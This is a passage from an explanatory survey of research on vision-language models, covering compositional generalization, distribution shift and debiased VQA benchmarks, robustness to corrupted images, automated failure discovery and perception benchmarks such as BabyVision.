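| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 93.0% | 81.2% | 17.4% | 31.2% |
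| Supervised, then reinforcement | – | – | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| RL-Ground (described below) | – | – | 28.6% | 52.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning on text taught the models each skill almost perfectly, but the share of combined problems they solved fell from nearly half to almost none. A likely reason is that they learned two fixed kinds of solution and applied only one of them even when a problem needed both.

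Reinforcement learning worked very well in text but much less well with pictures. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores with pictures were 74.6% on areas and 83.2% on positions. If a combined problem needed one success at each and the errors were independent, the model would score about 62% (0.746 × 0.832), but it scored 31.2%. This comparison is rough because the combined task needs two areas and its pictures could be larger than those used in training.

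The team's proposed remedy, RL-Ground, requires the model to describe the picture in words before reasoning and rewards it for correct intermediate results, such as the area of one shape. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the description alone lowered accuracy on the combined task from 31.2% to 28.0%. The rewards alone raised it to 39.6%, and both together raised it to 52.8%. The same rough calculation as before, based on the model's basic skills, now gives about 65%, so most of the gap between estimated and actual accuracy had closed.

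Li and colleagues also changed the goals, for example by asking for the farthest shape instead of the nearest. The new combined task asked for the larger of two areas, the target's and the farthest shape's. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.8% on it after supervised fine-tuning, 40.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 52.8% with RL-Ground. Ordinary reinforcement learning did better here than on the original combined task, perhaps because an error in the smaller area often doesn't affect the answer.

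These experiments support reinforcement learning over supervised fine-tuning when the training data is narrow. They don't show that supervised fine-tuning harms models in general, since developers normally use far more varied examples. RL-Ground also needs a program with access to the correct intermediate results, which are easy to get for computer-generated shapes but much harder to get for everyday photographs.

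### Parts from words and parts from pictures

The parts of a combination can come from the question, the picture or both. *Multi-Sourced Compositional Generalization in Visual Question Answering* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that compares these cases. Two words, such as "jeans" and "flowers", may appear in separate training questions but never in the same one. Two objects may appear in separate training pictures but never together. Or a word and an object may both appear in training, but never with the word in a question about a picture that contains the object.

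Their test, GQA-MSCG, has 35,000 questions from GQA. Every word and object in a question appears in GQA's training set, but at least one pair of them does not. Each question contains one, two or all three kinds of new pair.

LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, scored about 70% on questions with only one kind of new pair and 64.1% on questions with all three kinds. Qwen-VL, another open model from 2023, scored higher on questions with new pairs of words (72.2%) than on those with new pairs of objects or attributes in the picture (65.5%).

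Li, Ye and colleagues changed the training to improve such results. For each word or image region, their software finds similar words and regions in other training examples and mixes the features of those matches into the original. This is meant to give "dog" and a picture of a dog similar representations wherever they occur. Accuracy rose from 68.5% to 71.5% for Qwen-VL and from 72.4% to 74.2% for CFR, a much smaller model.

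It is doubtful that these questions are hard because of the new pairs. All the models tested on both sets scored higher on GQA-MSCG than on GQA's standard test, where LLaVA-1.5 scored 61.9% and Qwen-VL 55.0%. The two sets may differ in other ways, though, and a proper comparison would need equally difficult questions with familiar pairs. Questions with several kinds of new pair may also just contain more objects. A pair missing from GQA may well have been in the much larger datasets that LLaVA and Qwen-VL were trained on earlier.

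### More data or more varied data

Developers could try to improve a model's accuracy on new combinations by collecting more pictures of combinations already in the training data or pictures of more combinations. Uselis and colleagues compared these options by training image classifiers from scratch on simple pictures, such as coloured digits. With four times as many pictures of the same combinations, accuracy on new ones was still 60–80% lower than on familiar ones. When the training data included more than three quarters of all combinations, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most datasets.

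The result about quantity is weaker than it looks because the training data covered only three of nine combinations, with each colour paired with just one digit. A classifier could wrongly rely on colour alone to name the digit and still be right on every extra picture of the same three combinations.

Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* They generated scenes with several objects and reserved 20% of the possible combinations of properties, such as shape, size and material, for testing. They trained small question-answering networks on top of existing vision encoders. In two of their three artificial worlds, the training sets covered 80%, 40% or 20% of the combinations, and each set had 40,000 pictures.

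With the encoder DINOv2 and the larger of two answering networks, accuracy on new combinations in one world fell from 85.4% to 70.3% and then 55.4% as the training set became less varied. Accuracy on familiar combinations rose, because there were fewer of them to learn. A developer who looked only at an ordinary test score, which measures accuracy on familiar combinations, would therefore have chosen the training set that gave the lowest accuracy on new ones.

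More varied training pictures could also make up for having fewer of them. Nearly all the models trained on about 16,000 pictures from the most varied set did at least as well on new combinations as those trained on all 40,000 from the next most varied set. But in the world where this was examined most closely, variety made little difference with 8,000 pictures or fewer.

Kapl and colleagues also gave the answering network a list of every visible object's true properties instead of a picture. It scored almost 100% on new combinations after the most varied training, but barely reached 80% after the least varied. Better vision can't fix that part of the problem, because the network already had perfect information about the scene.

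They then tried encoders that summarise a scene in seven vectors, roughly one per object. These raised accuracy on new combinations by up to 12.3 points with a small answering network, but the advantage mostly disappeared with a larger one.

Image generators show a similar pattern. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) found that accuracy on new combinations fell as the researchers left more combinations out of training, especially for spatial relations, and that more data helped only a little.

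Uselis and colleagues have a theory of why variety matters. A model can generalize easily if its vector for a coloured shape is the sum of a vector for the colour and one for the shape. It can then place a blue square correctly without having seen one:

u(blue square) = u(blue circle) + u(red square) − u(red circle)

They prove that two combinations for each colour and shape are enough to learn all the rest, if the vectors add up in this way and are sufficiently independent. With ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 of the 100 combinations. In their experiments, however, this structure became strong only when training covered most combinations, so a model may need highly varied training data to acquire the structure that the proof assumes.

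CLIP and DINO only partly have this structure. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), the same researchers report that models with more of this structure do better on unseen combinations. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a model must have it to generalize reliably. The proof covers encoders that give an image the same vector regardless of the question, so it doesn't directly apply to a VLM's language model.

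### Whether the web already contains every pair

Some of these experiments used a few dozen combinations, while large models learn from hundreds of millions of images or more. Training at web scale may not remove the problem, because a model may still not have seen every pair.

The number of possible scenes makes this implausible for anything beyond simple pairs. With 1,000 kinds of object and 100 attributes, there are 100,000 objects with one attribute each, such as "white refrigerator". Placing two of them in order, with one of 50 relations between them, gives

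(1,000 × 100)² × 50 = 5 × 10¹¹ scenes

LAION-400M, a public collection often used to train CLIP models, has 400 million captioned pictures. Even if each showed a different one of these scenes, they would cover only 0.08% of the total. Many of the scenes are absurd, but if only one in a hundred made sense, there would still be 5 billion. Adding a third object, with its own attribute and a relation, multiplies the total by 5 million.

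There are only 100,000 pairs of one object and one attribute, so 400 million pictures could show each pair 4,000 times. But some pairs are common on the web and others are missing. Uselis and colleagues counted which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M's captions and found that most combinations never do. "Melted apple" is one of their examples of a rare or missing pair. Captions don't mention everything in a picture, so the pictures show somewhat more pairs than the captions mention.

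The claim that every pair has been seen is therefore false, at least for this collection, but models don't necessarily fail on the missing pairs. In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked for ordinary photographs whose captions mention a set of objects that never occurs together in a model's training data. When the task was to find a photograph from its caption, these made up 17–44% of the examples, depending on the model. CLIP models found the right photograph about as often for new sets of objects as for familiar ones.

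The model's success depended on how often each individual object appeared in its training data. Wiedemer and colleagues predicted this success from the geometric mean of those frequencies, (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n), where fᵢ is the number of training examples with object i. A single rare object sharply lowers this mean, so they recommend collecting more pictures of rare objects.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that the company an object keeps does matter. For each pair of words in LAION-400M's captions, they calculated the pointwise mutual information:

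PMI = log [p(word 1, word 2) / (p(word 1) × p(word 2))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if two words occur together as often as chance predicts and negative if they occur together less often. Researchers generated 200,000 pictures, each with a familiar object and a second item, and asked CLIP to name the familiar object. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of pairs with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. The gap was nearly the same for the largest CLIP model (13.4 points) as for the smallest (14.8 points).

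An image generator made these pictures and may have drawn unusual pairs badly. To check, Qu and Xie pasted small generated pictures of other objects into real photographs and found a 10-point gap. Training CLIP on such edited photographs cut the gap to 1 point on other edited photographs but barely changed the pattern on the fully generated pictures.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wiedemer and colleagues counted a search for "dog" and "piano" as a success if the right photograph was among the top ten results, which can happen if the model recognises each object separately. Qu and Xie required the model to pick one exact label despite a distracting second object, and they compared the most extreme pairs. CLIP probably recognises objects largely independently, but does somewhat worse when they appear in unlikely combinations. Neither result shows that it can tell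 which attribute belongs to which object in a new scene, and Wiedemer and colleagues expect that ability to be harder to predict.

The effect also appears in question answering. LLaVA-1.5 with a CLIP encoder trained on LAION-400M was 15 points more accurate on open-ended VQA v2 questions with the highest PMI than on those with the lowest. But Qu and Xie included the correct answer when calculating PMI, so a high PMI can also mean the answer is easy to guess from the question. The model also answered "yes" more often when the words in a question commonly occur together, at least when "yes" was correct. Part of the gap may therefore come from language priors rather than difficulty with new combinations.

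LLaVA-1.5 is too old to represent current frontier models, whose developers rarely disclose their training data. Outsiders may still be able to test these models, because word counts from LAION-400M predicted accuracy almost as well when LLaVA used OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on secret data.

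## What "out of distribution" means for a model trained on the web

A question that combines familiar parts in a new way is one example of distribution shift, the general term for differences between a model's training data and its test data. A test is "out of distribution" if its images, questions or answers occur with different probabilities than in the training data.

### Kinds of shift

Let v be an image, q a question and a the correct answer. The probability of meeting all three together splits into two factors:

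p(v, q, a) = p(v, q) × p(a | v, q)

The factor p(v, q) describes which pictures and questions appear, and p(a | v, q) is the rule that links them to an answer.

In a covariate shift, p(v, q) changes and the rule stays the same. For example, if a model trained on colour photographs is given a pencil drawing of a banana and asked "What fruit is this?", the answer is still "banana".

In an answer-prior shift, the distribution of answers to a given type of question, p(a | t), changes. Suppose a model learned from supermarket photographs, in which most bananas are yellow, and now has to answer "What colour is the banana?" for photographs of a plantation, where most are green. The rule for answering is the same, because "green" was also the right answer for a green banana in a supermarket. This is also a covariate shift, since a test with more green answers must have more pictures of green bananas.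 Researchers treat it separately because it exposes models that answer from expectation rather than from the image. The altered pictures of five-legged animals described earlier do something similar by making the usual answer wrong.

The answering rule p(a | v, q) can also change. For a picture of a shop at street level and the question "Which floor is the shop on?", the right answer is "the first floor" in the United States and "the ground floor" in Britain. The model needs to know which convention applies, so better vision can't help.

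### Tests that reverse the usual answers

Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, created an answer-prior shift by rearranging the existing VQA data. They grouped questions by their opening words and correct answer, so "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" went into the same group if both answers were "white". They then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set. The resulting dataset is called VQA-CP, for "changing priors". In one version of it, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

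The model that won the 2016 VQA Challenge scored 59.7% on VQA v2 but 36.3% on the rearranged version. A model that never saw the images fell from 43.0% to 16.0%.

A model could do well on such a test without looking at the images. Suppose all bananas are yellow or green, and "yellow" is right for 90% of the banana questions in training but only 10% in the test. A model that always answered "green" would get 90% of the test's banana questions right.

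| Model | Accuracy on questions like those in training | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "yellow" | 90% | 10% |
| Always answers "green" | 10% | 90% |
| Examines each picture and is right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% |

A model that always gives the answer that was rarer in training gets the best test score. Even random answers do well if they match the reversed frequencies in the test set. If 90% of the test answers are "green" and 10% are "yellow", a model that answers at random in those proportions would be right in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases.

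Many researchers tried to reduce models' reliance on the question by changing the training loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020), in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, compared three of these debiasing methods. One of them multiplies the model's probability for each answer by that answer's frequency in training:

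p_combined(a) ∝ p_model(a | v, q) × p_train(a | t)

Training makes the combined prediction as accurate as possible, and testing uses the model's prediction without the frequency factor. For a yellow banana, the training frequency already favours the right answer by nine to one, so the model has little to add. For a green one, the same odds favour the wrong answer. Even if the model gives "green" a probability of 0.9, the combined prediction is only 50% green, because 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. The model therefore gets most of its training signal from the exceptions. A related method, RUBi, adds a branch to the network that receives only the question and captures its biases during training, then removes the branch for testing.

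These methods were meant to make models use the picture, but a model can also score well on VQA-CP by favouring answers that were rare in training. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* with a method that ignored the images. For each type of question, it inverted the training frequencies of the answers and drew from the result at random. It scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on questions about numbers, better than any published method they compared. It scored almost zero on the remaining questions, which have too many possible answers for random guessing to work.

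They also took an ordinary trained model and blocked whichever answer it ranked highest. This raised its test accuracy on yes/no questions from 43.0% to 82.4%, but accuracy on questions that resembled the training data fell from 79.5% to 44.1%.

Teney and colleagues criticised three common practices:

1. Most methods exploited knowledge of how the test had been built, sometimes unintentionally.
2. VQA-CP had no separate validation set for choosing a model's settings, so most researchers chose them using the test set.
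3. To check performance on ordinary questions, researchers retrained their models on VQA v2. Opposite answers are about equally common there, so a method that reverses the prior does little visible damage.

Some methods may still have brought a real improvement. Teney and colleagues tried a penalty that lowers the probability of the correct answer when the question is paired with a random picture. A moderate penalty raised accuracy on open-ended questions from 44.0% to 46.0%, but lowered accuracy on familiar data by about two points. A stronger penalty gave a higher overall score, but only because of the yes/no and number questions. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both familiar and shifted data, and focusing on the open-ended questions.

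GQA-OOD, a test built by Kervadec and colleagues, avoids a reversal that models could exploit. It keeps GQA's normal training data and sorts the test questions into narrow groups, such as questions about objects on walls. An answer counts as rare if it occurs no more than 1.2 times as often as the average answer in its group. If a group has 90 yellow bananas and 10 green ones, the average is 50 and the limit is 60, so "green" is rare. Rare and frequent answers are scored separately, so a model that always chose unusual answers would do badly on the frequent ones.

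The best model tested scored 49.8% on rare answers and 57.7% on frequent ones. None of the debiasing methods helped with rare answers. The basic model scored 42.1% on them, compared with 35.7% after adding RUBi and about 31–32% with two versions of the multiplication method. One of those versions had the highest VQA-CP score in the comparison.

Kervadec and colleagues also trained a model that received a correct list of the objects in each picture instead of the picture. Its accuracy hardly depended on how rare the answer was. This suggests that models often fall back on common answers because they are unsure what the picture shows, which is reasonable when the evidence is weak. But the five-legged animals show that models can also fall back on common answers when the picture is clear.

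### When the training data is secret

VQA-CP and GQA-OOD work because researchers control each model's training data. Outsiders don't know what most current VLMs were trained on, so they can't tell what is out of distribution for those models. A model trained on all of VQA v2 has already seen VQA-CP's test questions and answers, because VQA-CP only rearranges VQA v2's data. According to Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, benchmark designers used to rely on keeping training and test data apart, but now often have to look for overlap afterwards.

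Researchers can study the problem with CLIP models trained on the public LAION-400M collection. These models do well on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings designed to differ from the photographs in ImageNet, an older training set. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues found near-duplicates of 3.1% of these drawings in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on the drawings least like anything in its training data and up to 69% on those with duplicates.

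To test whether LAION images similar to the test images explained CLIP's success, researchers removed them and retrained CLIP. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet, then deleted every LAION image that resembled the test image more closely. Accuracy on the corresponding tests fell only slightly, so CLIP doesn't depend mainly on near-copies of the test images. It may still depend on having seen many other drawings, since this procedure removes only close matches. A drawing that is unusual for a model trained on ImageNet can be ordinary for one trained on the web.

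How familiar something is to a model is also a matter of degree. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as kinds of animal or activity, appear in public training collections. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 dual encoders and image generators. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples f:

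accuracy ≈ α + β log₁₀ f

Under this formula, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a concept helps as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000, although the second step takes ten times as many new examples. The pattern remained when the researchers removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million, so near-copies don't explain it.

Like the earlier LAION-400M word counts, these counts may help outsiders judge models with secret training data, because concepts that are rare in one web collection tend to be rare in others, even when the collections were filtered differently. Udandarao and colleagues built a test of rare concepts, Let It Wag!, on which models trained on private collections also did much worse than usual. However, these experiments didn't cover VLMs that generate text, and a concept's frequency doesn't show whether a model has seen it from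 an unusual angle or in an unusual arrangement.

### A mathematical limit on the loss

In *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, Oh et al. (2025) try to relate the size of a shift to how much worse a model's answers become. They treat the data used for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, as its training distribution.

Their measure starts from mutual information, written I, which describes how much a query (an image and its text) reveals about the response. Responses vary more in some subjects than in others, so they subtract the mutual information between the query and the correct response:

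effective mutual information = I(query; model's response) − I(query; correct response)

They then prove an upper bound on how far this quantity can fall when the inputs shift. In its simpler form, the bound is

drop ≤ H × (√D_image + √D_text) + 8Δ^(1/4)

Here D_image and D_text measure how much the images and the texts differ from those in training, and are zero if they don't differ. H reflects how uncertain the responses can be, and Δ reflects how far the model's overall mix of responses is from the correct mix. A more general version adds terms for changes in how images and questions go together and in the answering rule.

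Oh and colleagues tested the simpler formula on four older LLaVA models under 61 shifts. They blurred pictures, added typos to questions, used harder photographs and translated questions into other languages. Larger values of the bound tended to go with larger drops, with a correlation of 0.75 for the artificial shifts and 0.57 for the natural ones.

A bound only limits the possible damage, so a large shift may be harmless. The simpler formula also assumes that the link between images and questions stays the same in both directions. If every question could accompany every image, this assumption would rule out any shift, so the formula strictly applies only in special cases. A question in Chinese may be far from the English examples used for instruction tuning but familiar to the language model from its earlier training. The framework can compare shifts from a chosen starting point, but it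 doesn't solve the problem of secret training data.

### The same rule with different pictures

Another approach is to fine-tune a model on known examples and then change the test, as ComPABench did with combinations of skills. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, used this approach to study covariate shift. They created three tasks, each with a fixed rule that the prompt also stated in words:

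- Add two handwritten numbers.
- Decide whether a row of handwritten 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s.
- Decide whether all objects with the same shape also have the same colour.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pictures with three-digit numbers, three binary digits or three objects, then tested it on pictures with three, five and seven digits or objects. They call this training "end-to-end" because the model learns to go straight from the picture and the rule to the final answer.

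Their alternative, VLC, is a neuro-symbolic method, which combines a neural network with explicit rules. It uses the VLM only to identify what is in the picture, such as "640, 280". Software then converts the two numbers to binary and feeds them to a logic circuit that people set up to do addition, which returns 920. In one version, the researchers also fine-tuned the VLM to recognise the digits or objects, again using only the three-item pictures.

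| Task and method | Three (as in training) | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, end-to-end fine-tuning | 79.7% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Addition, VLC | 54.6% | 57.8% | 52.1% |
| Addition, VLC with recognition training | 86.5% | 68.3% | 53.1% |
| Odd number of 1s, end-to-end fine-tuning | 99.8% | 46.6% | 52.0% |
| Odd number of 1s, VLC | 97.4% | 72.8% | 60.3% |
| Odd number of 1s, VLC with recognition training | 99.8% | 90.5% | 83.8% |
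| Shapes and colours, end-to-end fine-tuning | 100.0% | 64.3% | 57.8% |
| Shapes and colours, VLC | 96.0% | 90.0% | 92.2% |
| Shapes and colours, VLC with recognition training | 100.0% | 99.2% | 97.4% |

End-to-end fine-tuning produced nearly perfect scores on two of the tasks, but the model hadn't learned rules that worked for more objects. With five or seven binary digits, it did no better than guessing. Training the VLM only to recognise digits and objects transferred better, although it barely helped with seven-digit addition.

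A seven-digit sum looks different from a three-digit one and also takes more calculation, so part of the collapse may come from doing longer calculations without writing out the steps.

A further experiment kept the number of objects fixed and changed only their appearance, which lowered accuracy much less. Making the digits red barely affected the fine-tuned model. Rotating them by 10 degrees lowered its accuracy on addition from 79.7% to 63.6%, but made no real difference on the task with binary digits. On the shape task, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 79.8% with new colours and 72.9% with new shapes. VLC with recognition training scored 98.1% with new colours and 80.6% with new shapes, so it also had trouble with unfamiliar shapes.

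The collapse also depends on the model. After the same end-to-end training, InternVL3.5-8B scored 95.3% on the shape task with five objects and 97.7% with seven. It still failed with more binary digits, and its accuracy on addition fell from 92.7% with three digits to 13.5% with seven. For both models, VLC did better than end-to-end fine-tuning on every test with more digits or objects.

VLC has a large advantage because people gave it the correct rule in a form a computer can execute. In the binary-digit task, an ordinary Python program worked about as well as the circuit, so the benefit seems to come from applying the rule exactly. When Chen and colleagues had a small language model turn the verbal rules into logical formulas, the results for addition were almost entirely wrong. VLC also depends on accurate recognition. In a more realistic driving task, the VLM got all 21 labels right for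 only 37% of the ordinary test pictures, even after recognition training.

### Damaged and distorted images

People's photographs are often dark, blurred or badly compressed. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 small open models on pictures altered in 49 ways, most of them at three strengths, for a total of 133 settings. The questions came from MMMU-Pro and MMBench, a general test of visual understanding. The main comparison covers nine of the models, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families.

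How bad a picture looked did not reliably predict how much accuracy fell. On MMBench, strong darkening lowered accuracy by an average of only 1.6 percentage points, while mild glass blur, which distorts a picture as if seen through textured glass, lowered it by 8.1. Most mild alterations lowered it by a point or less. The worst setting for each model lowered its accuracy by 26 to 34 points, and the most harmful alterations included enlarging and warping the image.

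Familiarity may explain part of this pattern. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) suggests that VLMs handle many common kinds of image damage well because their training data contains many such images. Dark photographs are more common on the web than warped ones. But warping also moves or destroys fine detail, which darkening may leave intact. These results can't separate the two explanations.

Saxena and colleagues compare each loss with the benefit the model gets from having the image at all:

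relative corruption error = (accuracy lost through the alteration ÷ accuracy gained from the image) × 100%

Molmo2-8B, for example, scored 88.4% on MMBench with the original images and 40.0% without any, a gain of 48.4 points. The most harmful alteration lowered its score by 33.9 points, or about 70% of that gain. On MMMU-Pro, the nine models gained only 7 to 17 points from the images, so even a severely altered image couldn't lower their scores much. A small loss on that test is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

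Some of the reported losses aren't really failures. Inverting the colours lowered accuracy on MMBench by 10.1 points, but it also turns a white plate black. The researchers kept the original answers, so a model that correctly described the altered plate would lose marks. Turning a picture upside down also changes the correct answers to questions about what is above or below something.

### Searching for failures instead

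Choosing a shift in advance limits researchers to the weaknesses they think of. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, instead trained one VLM to find questions that another VLM gets wrong. Their method doesn't require any knowledge of the second model's training data. It uses three models:

1. A questioner looks at a photograph and writes questions about it.
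2. The target model answers them.
3. A verifier checks whether each question is clear and answerable from the image, and whether the answer is right.

Reinforcement learning then trains the questioner. In simplified form, its reward for each question is

reward = diversity × V × (1 − C) − penalty × (1 − V)

where V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the target answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The questioner thus gains from valid questions that the target gets wrong and loses from invalid ones. The diversity factor is higher for questions that differ from earlier successful ones in meaning and opening words.

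Jain and colleagues used 1,000 ordinary photographs, with Qwen2.5-VL-3B both asking and answering the questions. Before training, 32.2% of the valid questions got a wrong answer. After training, the share rose to 47.6%, compared with 39.9% for the prompting method behind the ConMe benchmark. The questions also became more complicated, such as one that asked for the traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign.

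Without the diversity factor, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, but the questioner kept reusing a few templates, such as "How many". Exploiting one reliable weakness was enough to raise the rate, so a high failure rate alone does not show that a search has been thorough.

The failure rates also include mistakes by the automatic judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which made the final assessments. People agreed with it about whether an answer was wrong in only 75% of the cases they checked. The targets were all small open models. The newest, Qwen3-VL-8B, had a failure rate of 29.4% with the original questioner and 39.0% with a larger one. The photographs were the same in both cases, so these figures depend on the questioner's skill as well as the target's weaknesses, and they don't show how often the model would fail on questions people normally ask.

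## Whether models fail at seeing or at reasoning

A search like Jain and colleagues' can find questions that a model gets wrong, but it doesn't show why. The model may have misread the picture, or it may have read it correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion. If models mostly misread pictures, training them to reason for longer looks like wasted effort.

### One mistake with three explanations

In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) sort models' mistakes by whether the model failed at perception, latent inference or reasoning. Perception is identifying what a picture visibly shows, such as which objects are in it, how big they are and which way they face. Latent inference is inferring what the picture doesn't show, such as what happened a minute earlier or what somebody intends. Reasoning is drawing a conclusion from facts of either kind.

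One question was whether the T in the large "WAL-MART" lettering above a shop front would land on the stop sign if it fell straight down. GPT-6 Astra answered yes, because the T was vertically aligned with the stop sign. The correct answer is no, because the stop sign isn't directly below the T. The two presumably line up only from the camera's position.

The model could have made this mistake in several ways:

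- It saw the stop sign as standing against the wall, which would be an error of perception.
- It had to estimate the distance between the sign and the wall, because a flat picture contains no direct record of depth, and it estimated badly. That would be an error of latent inference.
- It recognised that the stop sign stood nearer the camera, but compared only the left-right positions when it worked out where the letter would fall. That would be an error of reasoning.

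Guo and colleagues classify mistaking an overlap in the picture for an alignment in space as a perception error. This is a reasonable convention, but the model's answer fits all three explanations. A follow-up question, such as whether the wall or the stop sign is closer to the camera, would help distinguish them. The Extract and Solve tests described earlier do something similar for charts.

### Puzzles for young children

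*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites two tests from 2024 that had already found weaknesses in basic perception. In MMVP, models failed to tell apart images with clear visual differences. On BLINK, a set of classic vision problems that need no special knowledge, people scored 95.7%, far above the leading models of the time. Another 2024 paper is titled *Vision language models are blind*. The models in these studies are now obsolete.

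Chen and colleagues built BabyVision, a test of 388 puzzles that need little language or knowledge. They took the types of puzzle from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development, then searched the web for similar images. The 22 types include finding identical figures, following one line through a tangle, and counting stacked blocks when some are hidden. Two experts independently checked every answer.

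The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, while 16 adults scored 94.1%. The model scored 83.3% on one kind of line-following puzzle, where most other models scored close to zero, but 20.5% on counting blocks.

The comparison with children is much smaller. Eighty children from a single school, 20 each aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, did 20 of the puzzles in one 45-minute class. Most frontier models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. That is a difference of about four questions on a 20-question test, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of the gap.

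Some models have improved very quickly since then. Alibaba (2026) launched its largest Qwen3.8 model in August 2026, and its Qwen team has published BabyVision scores for a smaller model in the same family and several others. Some of the scores are marked "with CI", which presumably stands for "code interpreter", a tool that lets the model write and run programs while it works on the picture.

| | Without CI | With CI | Reported by |
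|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94.1% | – | Chen and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 49.7% | – | Chen and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.4% | – | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2% | – | Chen and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6% | – | Qwen |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | – | Qwen |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% | Qwen |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% | Qwen |

Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, scored more than twice as high as its predecessor of the same size. With the tool, it came within nine points of the adults. But Claude Opus 4.6 did no better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5.

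Training on similar puzzles may explain part of the rise. The test has been public since January. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 training puzzles of their own by much the same method, and any developer could do that on a larger scale.

### Whether language is the bottleneck

Chen and colleagues blame the early scores on a "verbalization bottleneck". In their view, a VLM translates the picture into language before it reasons, which keeps facts like "a red car on a road" but loses whatever language can't express, such as the exact curve of an edge. In one of their examples, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had to match three pieces of rubbish with three bins by following tangled lines. It described the routes in words, apparently switched lines at a crossing, and swapped two of the bins.

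This is a poor description of VLMs if taken literally, because they keep the visual tokens in their context while they write and never have to replace the picture with a description. A weaker version is more plausible. When a model works through a puzzle in steps, it writes its intermediate steps in words, which are poorly suited to recording a position on a winding line.

Chen and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, with reinforcement learning on their 1,400 training puzzles. Its overall score rose from 13.1% to 17.9%, but its score on following lines and paths fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They suggest that this training mostly improves reasoning in words, which is little help in following a line. But the model improved most, from 23.3% to 45.0%, at completing two-dimensional patterns, which belong to a category of puzzles that they say people solve by matching shapes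 directly, without describing them.

Letting a model draw its answer doesn't remove the difficulty by itself, which suggests that words may not be the main obstacle. The researchers adapted 280 of the puzzles for image generators, which had to mark the solution on the picture. The best of three, Nano Banana Pro, solved 18.3%, and none solved any of the mazes. These figures can't be compared directly with those for VLMs because the scoring is different.

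The newer Qwen scores are also hard to reconcile with a strict bottleneck. Chen and colleagues thought progress would probably require new architectures that preserve visual information throughout reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B keeps the basic architecture of the earlier Qwen3.5 models and still reasons in text, yet scored 65.7% without the tool. Much of the earlier weakness therefore seems to have come from training rather than from reasoning in words.

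### Questions about what the picture leaves out

The answer to a BabyVision puzzle is in the picture, at least in principle. Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS), which Guo and colleagues at Scale AI and Elorian built, is about things that people infer from a picture at a glance. It has 522 questions, 288 about still images and 234 about silent video clips that last up to 28 minutes. They cover four areas:

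- **Time and cause**, such as what happened earlier or what will happen next.
- **Space and objects**, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars.
- **Social understanding**, such as why somebody stops running after a bus.
- **Abstract inference**, such as what a hidden label on a beaker says, given the pattern of the labels beside it.

Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and three rounds of review cut these to 1,164, then 559, then 522 (15.1% of the original set). Reviewers rejected a question if zooming in on the right spot would make the answer obvious, if it needed calculation or specialist knowledge, or if people could reasonably disagree about the answer.

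Models answer in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 checks each answer against a list of required points. A correct answer must include every point on the list, though about 70% of the questions have only one. Each model attempts every question three times, and its score is the share of attempts that are correct.

| | All | Time and cause | Space and objects | Social | Abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
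| People | 93.1% | 97.0% | 94.9% | 89.1% | 89.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 58.2% | 53.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% |
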